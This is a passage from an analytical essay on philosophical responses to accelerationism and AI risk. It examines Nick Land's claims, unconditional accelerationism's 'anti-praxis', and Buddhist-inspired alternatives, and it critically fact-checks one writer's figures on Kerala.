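# Post-accelerationist responses to AI risk: accepting technological acceleration without doom, transhumanism or escape

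## What accelerationists claim, and what a response has to answer

Accelerationism is a family of views holding that capitalism and technology drive each other forward, and that people should understand this process, use it or speed it up. Its best-known exponent, the English philosopher Nick Land, thinks the process ends with machines replacing human beings. Some later writers agree that technological change reinforces itself, and several of them also agree that nobody controls it. But they do not conclude that a coming catastrophe makes everything else irrelevant, or that humanity is about to leave the human condition behind.

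"Post-accelerationist" is a descriptive label for these positions. The writers it fits do not form an organised school, and most of them do not use the term. They include online theorists, Buddhists, philosophers of technology, the founder of a futurist magazine, a cryptocurrency developer and a pope. They share the question of whether someone can accept the accelerationist premises and still find life meaningful, care about other people and refuse to escape, or whether some of the premises must be rejected first. Accelerationists have never agreed on what those premises are, so this section starts with the premises.

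### A word that began as a criticism

The word "accelerationist" comes from Roger Zelazny's science fiction novel *Lord of Light* (1967), in which the Accelerationists are a faction that wants to give ordinary people the technology their rulers keep for themselves. The critic Benjamin Noys gave the word its present sense in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). He used it to criticize French philosophers of the 1970s, chiefly Gilles Deleuze, Félix Guattari and Jean-François Lyotard, who wondered after the revolt of May 1968 whether the way out of capitalism was to push it further. In *The no-human future* (2026), an Aeon essay republished by QOSHE, the philosopher Vincent Lê quotes Noys's summary of the attitude, "the worse the better", and points out that Noys tied it to Land by name only in a later book.

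Land had reached this position well before it had the label. He lectured at the University of Warwick from 1987 to 1998 and helped found its Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a collective that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. His 1994 talk "Meltdown" contains most of his argument, and he gave it when most people were still getting used to the World Wide Web, as d'Ancona recalls in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*. He later had a breakdown, moved to Shanghai, and regained attention in the 2010s as a theorist of the anti-democratic right.

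Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, the left accelerationists, wanted to keep the technology but get rid of capitalism. In their *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), they accuse Land of confusing speed with acceleration. They argue that things move fast only within limits set by capitalism, and that the results are patent wars and slightly better gadgets. They would take over the existing infrastructure and use economic planning to direct it toward common ends, but they warn that technology, though necessary for this, is not sufficient without political action.

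Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), replied that Srnicek and Williams had drawn an artificial line. He wrote that anything that consistently feeds acceleration will by its essence be capital. This makes his position hard to refute but a little empty. If "capital" means whatever feeds acceleration, then saying that only capital does so doesn't settle who owns the factories and what they make, which is all that Srnicek and Williams were asking about.

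Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 and urges the fastest possible development of AI. One of its pseudonymous founders, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Its most famous sympathiser is the investor Marc Andreessen, who insisted in a 2023 manifesto that the "techno-capital machine" works for people. Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, sees e/acc as a survival of accelerationism's right-wing strand that now presents the old dystopia of corporations that have come alive as a promise. Militant accelerationism, in which far-right terrorists try to hasten social collapse and then build a white ethnostate, is a separate subject despite the shared name.

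### Land's argument, step by step

Land starts from cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat uses negative feedback to keep a room's temperature steady, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a murmur becomes a howl. Land sees modernity as a positive feedback loop in which trade pays for machines, machines make more goods to trade, and the proceeds pay for better machines. According to a profile in Epoch Magazine, he treats empires, banks, factories and laws as real, but as surface effects of this loop.

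People first build tools because they want what the tools make. But an owner who consumes the proceeds tends to lose out to one who invests them in better tools, and after enough rounds, making tools becomes the purpose of the whole system. In 2014 Land described this as means of production turning into ends of production. He knew that people had long complained about this feature of modern life, but he did not complain about it himself. In the 2017 essay he says that the process grows in order to grow, and calls mankind its "temporary host, not its master".

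Land turns this into a theory of AI by treating what markets do as thinking, or something close to it. A market takes in scattered information about what people want and what things cost, and turns it into prices, which people use to decide where to invest. On his account, capitalism has always been a machine intelligence, an early and clumsy one that had to run on human traders, and AI is the same process moving to better hardware. In "Meltdown", collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), Land writes that "as markets learn to manufacture intelligence", politics "tries to get a grip".

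It fails to get one, he thinks, because deliberation takes time and acceleration leaves less of it. Societies assume they will always have about as long to decide things as they had before. If change keeps speeding up and parliaments do not, that assumption is wrong, and any public debate about acceleration will probably begin too late to matter.

That leaves people with very little to do. "Meltdown" treats capital's remaining human features as merely a symptom of underdevelopment, and man as a "problem, drag" for capital to overcome. This is the reasoning behind its widely quoted sentence, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future."

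It is hard to say how literally to take this, because much of the writing is deliberately closer to fiction than to argument. But just before the famous sentence, Land lists the dates at which he says the process tightened: 1500, 1756, 1884, 1948, 1980, 1996, 2004, 2008, 2010, 2011. Each gap is half the one before it (256 years, then 128, then 64, down to one), so the series runs out in 2012, but the world continued past that date. A runaway history would have halving gaps like these, but Land offered no measurement to show that history follows this pattern.

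The Lithuanian study *The Ecstasy of Acceleration* examines Land's idea of capital as an intelligence alien to humanity. It finds his account of capitalism's real tendencies persuasive, but argues that his contradictions give good reason to doubt that capital has become independent of human subjects. That seems right, at least so far. Prices still depend on what people want, and companies still have owners whom a court can summon.

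### Four claims, and the gap before the last

Land's argument bundles together four claims that people can accept or reject separately.

- The feedback claim: technological and economic change speeds itself up.
- The control claim: human beings cannot collectively steer or stop the process.
- The replacement claim: the process ends with machines taking over the role of human beings.
- The endorsement claim: people ought to welcome the process or help it along.

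The accelerationists themselves do not all buy the whole bundle.

| | Feedback | Control | Replacement | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Yes | Yes, with concessions in 2014 | Yes | Usually |
| Srnicek and Williams | Partly: capitalism now holds technology back | No | No | Of technology, not of capitalism |
| Effective accelerationism | Yes | Not consistently | Divided | Yes |

Accelerationists disagree about the claim, listed under "control", that nobody can control the process. Srnicek and Williams reject it because they want what they call mastery over society and its environment. Followers of e/acc campaign against regulation on the ground that it would slow AI down, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can. Land has changed his position. In 2014 he allowed that a state, a company or an intelligence agency might change the course of the process, and that on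 some courses it might never reach its end. By October 2025 he was telling Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that nobody controls the process and that the only agency left is to cooperate with it. He did not explain to her why his 2014 concessions no longer hold, and in the meantime companies and governments have tried pauses and laws. Noys suspects that the control claim comes to look obvious because writers who treat technology as a mythic force stop asking who controls it.

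Even if Land is right about feedback, control and replacement, it does not follow that we should endorse the process. Claims about what is happening and what will happen cannot by themselves show that it is good. An oncologist can be certain that a tumour feeds its own growth, that no treatment will stop it and that the patient will die, without thinking any of this good.

Land's answer, in blog posts of the 2010s, was that everything people value came out of evolution, through an enormous amount of killing, and that no human value is independent of this history, so we can't use any of them to judge it. He thinks evolution has really favoured intelligence that gets better at becoming more intelligent. He concludes that this is the only purpose with any real basis, and that a human being who objects is just one product of the process complaining about the rest of it.

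This is a serious argument, but it confuses where a value comes from with what is valued. Parental love exists because it helped to spread genes, yet parents love their children and would not trade them for more copies of their genes. Likewise, a sense of cruelty that evolution produced is still about cruelty, and we can use it to judge evolution.

The claim that nobody can steer or stop the process makes endorsing it even odder, because urging people to help it along then seems pointless. An accelerationist can reply that competition makes efforts to speed up last and efforts to slow down fail, since a company that speeds up takes the market from one that slows down. That asymmetry is real, but it means that people's actions affect at least the timing, so the process is not entirely beyond their control.

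Land's enthusiasm for the process varies. He told Sobchak that the acceleration "isn't progress" and that optimism and pessimism don't apply to it. A few months later he visited San Francisco, and Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a reprint of a New Yorker report, describes him as thrilled by the technology companies he met there. Successionism is the view that it is acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Although both camps want the same next step, Andreessen's version of acceleration, in which the machines serve people, appears to be the opposite of successionism.

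### Feedback and runaway

People can check the feedback claim, but no experiment will settle the endorsement claim. The feedback loop is unusually short in AI because AI systems help build better AI systems.

How much that speeds up research depends on what else the research needs. If writing code takes up half the time of a project and machines make it instant, the project goes only twice as fast, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish.

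Land also skips over the difference between feedback and runaway growth. In 2014 he wrote that feedback processes are either explosions or traps, which leaves out feedback that amplifies progress and then levels off. Suppose one unit of progress in AI leads to *g* further units by helping with research, those lead to *g*² more, and so on. If *g* is below one, the total levels off at 1/(1 − *g*), so the loop doubles the original progress when *g* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *g* is 0.9. The total grows without limit only if *g* is one or more. Someone can know that AI helps with AI research without knowing how large *g* is.

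Land's larger circuit, in which profits buy machines and machines bring in profits, raises the same question. The New Yorker report reprinted by Kritik Bakış puts the building of AI infrastructure at almost 40% of growth in US gross domestic product as of 2025. That figure measures only spending, and the circuit can sustain itself only if the machines earn enough to pay for the next round.

So the modest version of the feedback claim is easy to believe, and a critic of Land loses little by granting it. Whether the runaway version is true is still an open question. Anyone who bases a whole attitude to life on it, whether hopeful or desperate, is assuming a value of *g* that they do not know.

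### Two endings for the same story

People do build on it, and they mostly reach for one of two endings.

The apocalyptic framing treats AI as leading to one final catastrophe that gives the present its whole meaning. The best argument for it is that societies recover from wars, plagues and bad governments, and sometimes learn from them, but nobody recovers from extinction. If machines that outdo people at nearly everything may arrive within years, and nobody yet knows how to make them safe, then everything else worth caring about, from a child's schooling to the climate, depends on getting through those years. On this view, the risk of extinction outweighs all other concerns even if disaster is far from certain, so it ought to govern what people do now.

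Researchers use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Someone can believe that AI poses such a risk, spend a career working on it, and still think a school is worth running for the sake of the children in it this year. The framing becomes apocalyptic when the school matters only as something the catastrophe might interrupt.

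Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. The transhumanist framing makes this the end point of acceleration. Its strongest argument starts with medicine, which has pushed back natural limits for centuries, and hardly anyone regrets the eradication of smallpox. Ageing causes immense suffering and death, and it would be strange to accept it only because it has been incurable so far. The replacement claim strengthens the case. If unaltered humans are going to fall behind machines, then altering humans, by implants or by copying minds into computers, is a way for something human to survive the near future. Noys calls merging with technology a "pseudo-solution" because it leaves the question of who controls the technology as open as before.

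Expecting doom or a transhuman future can turn into escapism, which means placing what matters outside the shared present, in a future machine, an uploaded life, an expected catastrophe or a private retreat. It need not do so, since a researcher on ageing, for example, may be thinking of her patients the whole time.

### What an answer would have to do

According to the report in Kritik Bakış, about a hundred people attended Land's evening in San Francisco, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. One person asked him what the point of politics is if humanity is doomed, and another asked what the point is of having children. The musician Grimes said that she felt an urge to make it stop and see beauty more. Land replied that AI would persuade her that technology eating the universe is more beautiful.

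These were good questions and deserved better answers. They also suggest three tests for any position that accepts some of Land's premises but rejects his conclusions.

A response has to give people something to do that stays worthwhile even if nobody ends up steering the whole process. An attitude is not enough, because Land already has one. This requirement is hardest to meet for writers who fully accept the control claim, such as the unconditional accelerationists of about 2017, who refused programmes meant to steer the process, a stance they called "anti-praxis".

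A position has to direct its holder's care to others. It must give them a reason to notice who is losing a job, a home or a life as things speed up, and to do something about it. A position can keep its holder busy for a lifetime and leave everyone else out. Land's early writing suggests how this can happen. In "Meat", another essay in *Fanged Noumena*, he retells the story of Kurtz, the renegade colonel of the film *Apocalypse Now*, as a man who destroys his own compassion to become capable of the worst.

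A response should stay in the shared present, which means valuing the people and places that exist now for themselves, and not only as the run-up to something else. Mind uploading fails this test, as does waiting for the end of the world, or moving to a cabin in the woods to get away from other people. A response can still plan ahead, as foresters and parents do, and worrying about the year 2040 is not in itself escapist.

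A position can also pass all three by dropping one of Land's premises without saying so, most easily the control claim. There is nothing wrong with that, but it differs from accepting the premises and living well with them.

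## Unconditional accelerationism: how to act without steering

Unconditional accelerationism, or u/acc, took shape in blog posts and Twitter threads in 2017. Its writers held a nearly absolute version of the claim that people cannot control acceleration, and then had to work out what anyone should do.

Three writers matter most here. Edmund Berger published an essay on political action in March 2017. Vincent Garton, then a student of history and political theory at Cambridge, followed in June with "Unconditional accelerationism as antipraxis". Matt Colquhoun, who writes the blog Xenogothic, spent several years explaining and partly revising both men's ideas. The current was small and soon faded. Wielgosz (2024), though a sympathetic reader, calls it ephemeral in *Anty-polityka i Zewnętrze*.

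### Acceleration with strings attached

The word "unconditional" is a criticism of other accelerationists, who attach a condition, a desired outcome, to a process that u/acc writers think nobody directs. The left wing wants acceleration to lead to a planned economy after capitalism. The right wing, mostly readers of Land, wants it to break up states into competing territories that owners run like companies. In *Leviathan Rots*, Garton (2017) called for a theory that moves beyond both restoring the state and multiplying it.

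Garton was ruder in "Acceleration without Conditions", which Colquhoun quotes at length in a 2019 primer that the site Neon Vagabond reproduces. He accuses the left of a "pretence to control over the uncontrollable". He says the right designs its governments with "bureaucratic pedantry", and he compares its worry about shaping the explosion to that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk. He also dismisses the right's transhumanist hopes.

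Garton mostly asserts that nobody can steer, while Berger gives an argument for this claim in *Unconditional Acceleration and the Question of Praxis*, which the blog Synthetic Zero reposted. He starts from Marx's formula for capital, in which money buys a commodity that sells for more money, which is then reinvested. As this loop spreads, more and more things depend on one another, and anyone who wants to steer has to keep track of them all.

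Berger's best evidence comes from "homeostats", boxes that the British cybernetician Ross Ashby built and wired together so that each kept changing its internal settings until the whole set came to rest. Berger quotes the historian Andrew Pickering, who reports that four fully connected boxes with 25 possible states each could settle in a couple of seconds, while a hundred would need far longer than the age of the universe. Four boxes have 25⁴ combined states, or about 390,000, while a hundred have 25¹⁰⁰, a number with 140 digits. The only way to reach stability in a reasonable time is to reduce the variety. Berger therefore concludes that a government that really wanted to steer would have to restrict the movement of people, goods and money, and stop people from inventing tools.

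This is a good argument against planning everything, but it doesn't show that nothing can be steered, which is what u/acc needs. Ashby's result depends on every box being connected to every other. If someone divides the hundred boxes into twenty-five separate groups of four, they all settle within seconds or so. Real economies don't divide that neatly, and Berger could reply that trade keeps reconnecting the groups. He does say that decentralised planning fails for the same reason as centralised planning, but only briefly. People also often steer by holding one thing fixed and letting the rest change. Governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer without having to plan the chemical industry.

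Berger also writes that collective intervention becomes impossible "in the long-run", which leaves room for interventions that work for a time. A labour law that lasts forty years covers somebody's whole working life, even if it doesn't last forever. Michael James, who commented under the essay, thought Berger's claim was an ontological one "masquerading as practical concern".

The three writers aren't quite unconditional themselves. Garton's unconditional accelerationist "celebrates and intensifies" the fire of modernity, which seems to require someone able to intensify it. An earlier essay on accelerationism, e-flux's *Abysmal Plan*, compares this sort of endorsement to "waving a flag as a juggernaut surges past". Berger recommends his approach to people who want to dissolve the state or monopoly capitalism, so it still serves a desired outcome. Colquhoun hopes for something after capitalism,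 as the left accelerationists do.

### What anti-praxis rules out

"Praxis" is the Marxist term for action that puts theory into practice, so many readers took "anti-praxis" to be a ban on action.

Berger objects to a mass subject, such as a class, a party or a nation, trying to steer the process. He has nothing against praxis if it just means acting in the world, as long as people acknowledge "the limits and the inevitable dissolution of things". He suggests "anti-collective means of intervention" as a clumsier but clearer name for his view. As large organisations lose control of what is happening around them, he expects decisions to pass to smaller firms and eventually to individuals. He approves of practices such as agorism, which means trading where the state can't reach, and "exit", which means leaving a system instead of reforming it.

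Garton's version is more of a mood. He thinks the question radicals have asked since Lenin, "What is to be done?", assumes that human beings are in charge. To anyone who insists on asking it, he answers "Do what thou wilt" and "Let go", and he explicitly rejects "Do nothing" as the dullest possible answer. If nobody's decisions settle the outcome, people don't have to justify each action by what it contributes to that outcome. They are free to pursue what they think is good or interesting, while knowing that the process will mostly serve ends other than theirs.

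Land's advice was to "do nothing". *A Further Fragment on Unconditional Accelerationism*, which Colquhoun published on Xenogothic in September 2020, distinguishes this from anti-praxis because people were still confusing the two. Colquhoun defines praxis as institutionalised practice, the kind of action that a party or a recognised movement prescribes, and describes anti-praxis as "de-institutionalised". The 2019 primer compares accelerationism to the theory of gravity. It would be silly to demand a praxis of gravity, since the theory describes what everyone is up against and people decide for themselves what to do about it.

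Two days after that definition, in Xenogothic's *Passing Paradoxes* (2020), Colquhoun added that anti-praxis doesn't exclude joining other kinds of action when circumstances call for it. This view is much milder than Berger's. Someone who holds it can vote, strike or join a tenants' union, as long as she doesn't expect these actions to steer capitalism.

Colquhoun's main illustration is the history of sex. Over the last century people's sexual lives outgrew marriage, and Colquhoun concludes that people should follow their instincts and let institutions adapt. The example is awkward for anti-praxis because institutions adapted largely as a result of praxis. Campaigners organised for decades to change the laws on divorce, contraception and homosexuality.

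### Being worthy of what happens

So far, people know what they may do but have little reason to do any of it. Colquhoun looked for a reason in *The Logic of Sense* (1969) by Gilles Deleuze, the French philosopher whom accelerationists already claimed as an ancestor. Deleuze writes that ethics either makes no sense at all or means "not to be unworthy of what happens to us". The line is also used outside philosophy, in UU Spokane's sermon *To Remain Worthy of What Happens to Us* (2021).

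Deleuze took the idea behind it from the Stoics, who distinguished bodies from events. When a knife cuts flesh, the knife and the flesh are bodies. Being cut is an event, something that becomes true of the flesh but that nobody could pick up or weigh. The wounded person can't undo the cut, but she can help shape what it comes to mean in her life. Deleuze calls her the "quasi-cause" of the event because she didn't bring it about but can make what comes of it her own.

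Deleuze's model was the poet Joë Bousquet, who was paralysed by a bullet in 1918, at twenty-one, and wrote from his bed for the rest of his life. Xenogothic's *Joe Bousquet and the Morality of Language* (2022) presents an essay on him by the philosopher Ferdinand Alquié. Alquié says that most people in that position would have written to forget, but Bousquet devoted his poetry to deepening the wound so that it would stop being something external to him. Deleuze thought a person can will something in what happened without willing that it had happened, so Bousquet did not have to be glad about the bullet. Deleuze did not admire resignation either, which he suspected was another form of resentment.

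Colquhoun applied this to capitalism in Xenogothic's *Fragment on the Event of “Unconditional Acceleration”* (2018), where "our task is only to make ourselves worthy of the process". This is a slip, or at least a large step, because Deleuze asks people to be worthy of an event in their lives, while Colquhoun asks them to be worthy of the process that causes such events. That is a bit like asking Bousquet to be worthy of the First World War. Colquhoun softens the claim in the 2020 essay, explaining that we should make ourselves worthy of the process in the sense that "it isn't going to make itself worthy of us". Read that way, the advice is to bring one's own standards, because the process won't supply any.

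### The Stoic comparison

This resembles Stoicism, and not by coincidence. Sellars (1999), in *The Point of View of the Cosmos*, finds it tempting to describe Deleuze's practical philosophy as "living according to nature", which was the Stoics' motto. The Stoic Epictetus, who taught around the year 100, opens his handbook by distinguishing what is up to us, such as our judgements, desires and aversions, from what is not, such as our bodies, property, reputations and positions. A wise person works on what is up to her and accepts the rest.

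The Stoics thought people should act as well as they can while accepting what they cannot control. They compared a good life to archery, where the archer does everything she can to shoot well, but a gust of wind may still carry the arrow off. A 2022 Edinburgh University Press post on Deleuze and the Stoics describes a sharper form of the difficulty, in which fate fixes everything we do, yet each of us has to act now, whether we want to or not. According to the post, the Stoics responded by laughing and by willing what happens as it happens.

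An unconditional accelerationist can borrow the archer, but other parts of Stoicism don't transfer. The Stoics trusted the universe because they thought a divine reason ordered it for the best, so willing what happens meant agreeing with something wiser than oneself. Colquhoun thinks capital is indifferent to us, and it is much harder to persuade people to love an indifferent process.

Epictetus also thought that our desires were up to us, but Colquhoun disagrees. Xenogothic's *A Matter of Style* (2020) records an exchange in which another accelerationist proposed that anti-praxis means following one's desire. Colquhoun replied that this is a "non-argument" in a system that monopolises desire so well. If that is right, not all our desires are up to us, and an unconditional accelerationist who does what she wants can't be sure that the desire is her own.

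### A translator loses her trade

Suppose a woman has translated contracts and appliance manuals for twenty years. Her agencies now send her machine drafts to correct, at a third of the old rate, and they send fewer each month. What should she do, according to this ethic?

On this view, she would first have to give up some ways of responding. She shouldn't spend her evenings collecting the machine's mistakes to prove that it will never replace her, because it mostly has. She also shouldn't decide that her twenty years of work were worthless, or talk herself into cheering for the software. Each of these responses makes the meaning of her life depend on the event.

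Then she would look for some part of the event that she can will. Perhaps she knows exactly where her two languages fail to match, which she never got to use when translating washing-machine manuals. She could translate a novelist she has always liked, or interpret for patients at hospital appointments where a wrong word matters. Garton would tell her to do whichever she thinks is good, with some irony about where it leads, since even her corrections may help train the next system. Berger would probably suggest she start a small outfit of her own, away from the agencies. Colquhoun would add that she can join the translators' association and fight for better rates, as long as she doesn't make her whole life depend on winning.

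This is decent advice, and better than most of what people hear when they lose their work, but it doesn't help her pay her rent. It also treats her situation as something that just happened to her, when part of it was a decision. An identifiable person at the agency, whom she could email, chose to pay a third of the old rate and might have chosen half.

### Passivity, and the loan of a strategy

U/acc writers do not recommend giving up, although the most common charge against u/acc is that it amounts to this. Wielgosz notes that nobody in the movement proposed passivity, and he reads anti-praxis as a call to make things, in art and science as well as in politics.

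The best defence is an anecdote that Colquhoun retells about the poet and environmentalist Gary Snyder. Snyder told an audience that nature would outlast human foolishness and didn't need us to save it. Someone asked why, then, anyone should work to stop the destruction. "Because it is a matter of character," he said, and added that it was also a matter of style. That reason doesn't depend on winning, so it holds even if the control claim is true, and it passes the first of the three tests. Researchers on existential risk would object that even a small chance of steering may be worth a great deal, but that is a reason to do more, which Snyder's answer allows.

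Ray Brassier, a philosopher who knew Land's work well, made a better objection, which a reader put to Colquhoun in the comments on the primer. It concerns people who have tactics but no goal for them to serve. "Someone with a strategy will soon commandeer your tactics," Brassier warned. The translator who does good work in her own way, but has no view about where the trade should go, may end up providing cheap quality control for a company that has one.

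Colquhoun answered that accelerationism is an attempt to understand a complex system and offers no strategy, and that people who need one should think about it separately. Berger later made the same argument in a comment that Colquhoun republished in Xenogothic's *Accelerationism and Ideological Breakdown*, writing that someone can make an accelerationist analysis without being an accelerationist in politics. This answers the charge, but if the strategy has to come from somewhere else, u/acc offers no guidance on how to live, and the claim about control becomes the much weaker claim that nobody steers the whole. Wielgosz concedes that the result looks like a return to traditional left-wing politics with a new justification.

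White supremacists and then e/acc took over the word "accelerationism", which is something like what Brassier had feared. In Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023), Colquhoun wrote that accelerationism had once been a weapon but was now "blunted beyond repair". Later that year, in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Colquhoun dismissed e/acc as rebranded market optimism.

### Whether it gives anyone a reason to care

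Michael James raised the question of care in a comment on Berger's essay, within weeks of the movement's beginning. He asked why anyone would want acceleration that didn't connect with human interests, and warned that a process without deliberation leads to "praxis without ethics".

Garton's freedom allows the translator to sit with hospital patients if she thinks that is good, but nothing in "Do what thou wilt" stops her from selling her old colleagues a worthless retraining course if she thinks that is good. Snyder's answer has the same gap, since acting from character helps other people only if one's character is already kind. The Stoics filled this gap by counting justice among the virtues and holding that all human beings are kin because they share in reason. U/acc adopts the Stoic attitude without this belief in kinship. It also has no equivalent of the Buddhist bodhisattva, who vows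 to free all beings from suffering.

Its defenders reply with an idea from Deleuze, who wanted people to live what he called "a life", which is less private than "my life". Colquhoun makes this central to the 2018 fragment. A translator who sees that she shares the event with thousands of others may stop treating it as a personal humiliation, and that could well turn her towards them. Colquhoun also points to the trans writers in the u/acc circle, one of whom wrote an essay on "gender accelerationism". The dissolution of the old institutions can be a relief to people they kept out, and a theory that includes this takes some people's experience into account.

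Still, an impersonal outlook is just as compatible with indifference. The Italian collective Gruppo di Nun, which is close to u/acc but not part of it, is an extreme example. According to Zager (2024), in *Speed, demon! Accelerationism's rhetoric of weird, mystical, cosmic love*, the group recommends embracing extinction as a form of cosmic love. Garton's tone also weakens the case for care, because his "Olympian laughter" is directed at people who propose to save humanity, whereas the Stoic laughs at his own predicament. Bousquet's case is incomplete too. A paralysed man who spends decades in bed needs other people to wash and feed him, but an ethic modelled on his wound gives those people no particular place. Colquhoun seems to have felt some of this, and admitted in Xenogothic's *Parameters of Change* (2021) to a lasting anxiety about affirming what capitalism produces, even when that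 is opposition to capitalism. On the second test, then, u/acc permits care but gives no reason for it.

### Inside and outside

The third test is whether a position stays in the shared present. The ethic that unconditional accelerationism borrowed does better on this test than the movement itself. Bousquet refused to use his art as an escape, and the translator who goes to the hospital is in the same room as someone who needs her.

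But u/acc also has a goal, which its writers call "the Outside" and Wielgosz describes as radically different from what we know. The primer asks readers to "exacerbate" the tearing apart of the human subject to reach it. This goal again moves what matters out of the present, to a place nobody can describe, and it fits badly with Garton's scorn for transhumanists. Berger's exit is easier to picture, but it can come close to the private retreat that the test was meant to catch. It is also mostly open to people with savings and a skill that someone will still pay for, and the translator is running out of both.

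## Buddhist versions: compassion inside an accelerating world

In Mahayana Buddhism, the branch that spread through Tibet, China and Japan, the ideal person is the bodhisattva, who could leave the cycle of birth, suffering and death but works to free everyone else from it. This ideal gives people a reason to care about others, which unconditional accelerationism lacked, and it applies whether or not anyone controls where the world is heading. Several writers have tried to combine it with an accelerationist view of technology, first as a way to live and later as a way to design AI.

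### A companion for Prometheus

Zelazny's *Lord of Light* already combined accelerationism and Buddhism. Its hero, Sam, is on the Accelerationist side and plays the part of the Buddha against rulers who pose as Hindu gods. Vit Van Camp's essay *Prometheus and Boddhisattva* (2017), written for a festival lecture, takes the combination seriously and calls it "#Dharmaccelerate", from "dharma", the word for the Buddha's teaching.

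Van Camp is responding to the left accelerationists, who want to plan the future. The mythical figure behind such plans is Prometheus, whose name means "forethought" and who stole fire from the gods for human beings. But investors also use forethought when they hedge, as do marketers when they invent a need to sell to. In Plato's version of the myth, the gods later give everyone an equal share of justice and reverence. Van Camp adds that capital and power were never shared equally. Prometheus can teach people how to get what they want, but not whom to look after on the way. Van Camp calls what Prometheus provides "an algorithm" and looks to the Bodhisattva for "an ethics."

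People fall ill, suffer and die before the planned future arrives, and would still do so afterwards. Van Camp thinks nobody can escape their own death by identifying with a fantastic future. He takes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas the idea that compassion has to begin now, face to face. This comes close to what Srnicek and Williams dismiss as "folk politics", a preference for local and immediate action over large-scale organisation. Van Camp knows this, and wants a plan for the future that is based on an ethics of the present.

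Van Camp doesn't say what to do when the two conflict. Suppose a government can pay for more nurses this winter or for a laboratory that will make medicines cheaper in twenty years. An ethics of the present favours the nurses. But the bodhisattva, who was supposed to correct Prometheus, cares about all beings at all times, including patients twenty years from now, and might well agree with Prometheus and choose the laboratory. Van Camp also has an easier task than the unconditional accelerationists did. The left accelerationists never accepted that the process is beyond human control, so he doesn't have to explain what compassion can achieve if it is.

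### Solidarity as a test

*Cutting Through Spiritual Colonialism* (Gupta, 2020) is angrier. Vinay Gupta was born in Scotland, designed a cheap refugee shelter called the hexayurt, and runs a company that tracks where goods come from. He wrote the essay in one sitting during the first months of the covid pandemic. He is a Hindu yogi who takes Gandhi as his model, not a Buddhist, but he defends Asia's contemplative traditions as a group.

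Gupta says that people need three "vanishing points" to see the world in perspective, as a painter does. The first is technological acceleration, meaning the exponential growth since about the industrial revolution in what people can do with matter and energy. He thinks we can't understand most of this change, "much less manage" it, so he accepts the feedback claim and most of the control claim. The second is limits to growth. By his figures, the average American emits about 15 tons of carbon dioxide a year, and a sustainable level would be about three. The third is what he calls the invisible hierarchy of abuse, the harm that people know about and agree not to look at, from cruelty in English boarding schools to the factory that made the Mac he is typing on.

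The three are connected because acceleration multiplies what people can make and use, the limits mean that other people bear the consequences, and people let this continue by looking away. Land thinks capitalism is an intelligence with a direction of its own. Gupta compares it to a fire, which burns without a purpose, and thinks that people who need a purpose are bound to be miserable under capitalism.

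His harshest criticism is for people who believe that enough meditation or psychedelic drugs will tip humanity into a higher state of consciousness. He argues that "if there is no human solidarity, then no awakening has occurred." San Francisco fails this test, he says, because after sixty years of spiritual experiment, its residents still step over homeless people. He says Kerala, in southern India, passes it, and describes its 60 million people as one of the poorest populations in the world, yet with nearly universal literacy and European rates of birth and life expectancy.

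The population figure is badly wrong. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, puts the population at 35.8 million for 2022-23 in its *Summary Report for the State of Kerala* (2025), and StatisticsTimes' *Population of Kerala* projects about 36.2 million for 2026. Kerala is also not among the poorest places in the world, or even in India. Its output per head in 2024-25 was 346,437 rupees (roughly $4,000), compared with 234,859 rupees for India as a whole, according to PRS's *Kerala Budget Analysis 2026-27*.

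The rest of the example holds up fairly well. NITI Aayog reports literacy of 94% at the 2011 census, against 73% nationally, and six infant deaths per thousand births in 2020. Life expectancy that year was 75, five years above the Indian average and about five below the European Union's. Kerala's birth rate is at a European level. Kerala Kaumudi's *Increase in life expectancy, child-free couples and senior citizens; Kerala in 2051* (2026) puts it at 1.5 children per woman. As in Europe, the low birth rate has led to an ageing population. South First's *Rising lifestyle diseases in ageing Kerala* cites a state forecast that 8.4 million people, nearly a quarter of the population, will be sixty or over by 2036. Unemployment is also more than twice the national rate.

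Kerala achieves a lot on a modest income, though that income is higher than Gupta thinks. He credits this to people taking care of each other and suggests, while deferring to experts, that the spiritual leader Ammachi's influence may have helped. But Kerala was well ahead of the rest of India in literacy before Ammachi was born in 1953, and its governments then spent decades on schools, clinics and land reform. This counts as solidarity, but much of it came through elections and taxes. Kerala is his best example, yet its people deliberately steered a good part of their own development, which fits poorly with his claim that we can't manage most change.

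Gupta recommends Gandhi's method. Indians once refused English machine-made cloth, and Gupta wants people now to buy nothing that contains "poison, torture, murder, or slavery". He admits that doing this completely would mean dropping out of society, and that he himself eats meat. Still, people can start right away, and the practice directs their attention to whoever made the things they buy. Surprisingly, although he argues at length against spiritual escape, he says that the billionaires who want a backup of life in space are "not wrong", because the nuclear weapons are real and nobody trusts the people in charge of them.

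### Measuring a mind by what it cares about

*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) uses the bodhisattva as the basis of a proposal for engineers. Thomas Doctor is a scholar of Buddhism in Kathmandu, and his four co-authors include Olaf Witkowski, who works on AI, and the biologist Michael Levin. They wanted a way to compare the intelligence of bacteria, dogs, robots and creatures nobody has built yet.

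They define stress as the gap between the state an agent is in and the state that would be best for it. Care is concern for relieving stress, and intelligence is the ability to find and pursue that relief. They measure an agent by the largest goal it can work towards in space and time, and call the range of its possible goals its cognitive light cone, after the physics diagram showing which events a flash of light could reach. A bacterium can try to manage the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns, but probably can't care about something a hundred miles away and two months off. Humans can care about what happens after they die. An agent can also care about things it has no power to affect.

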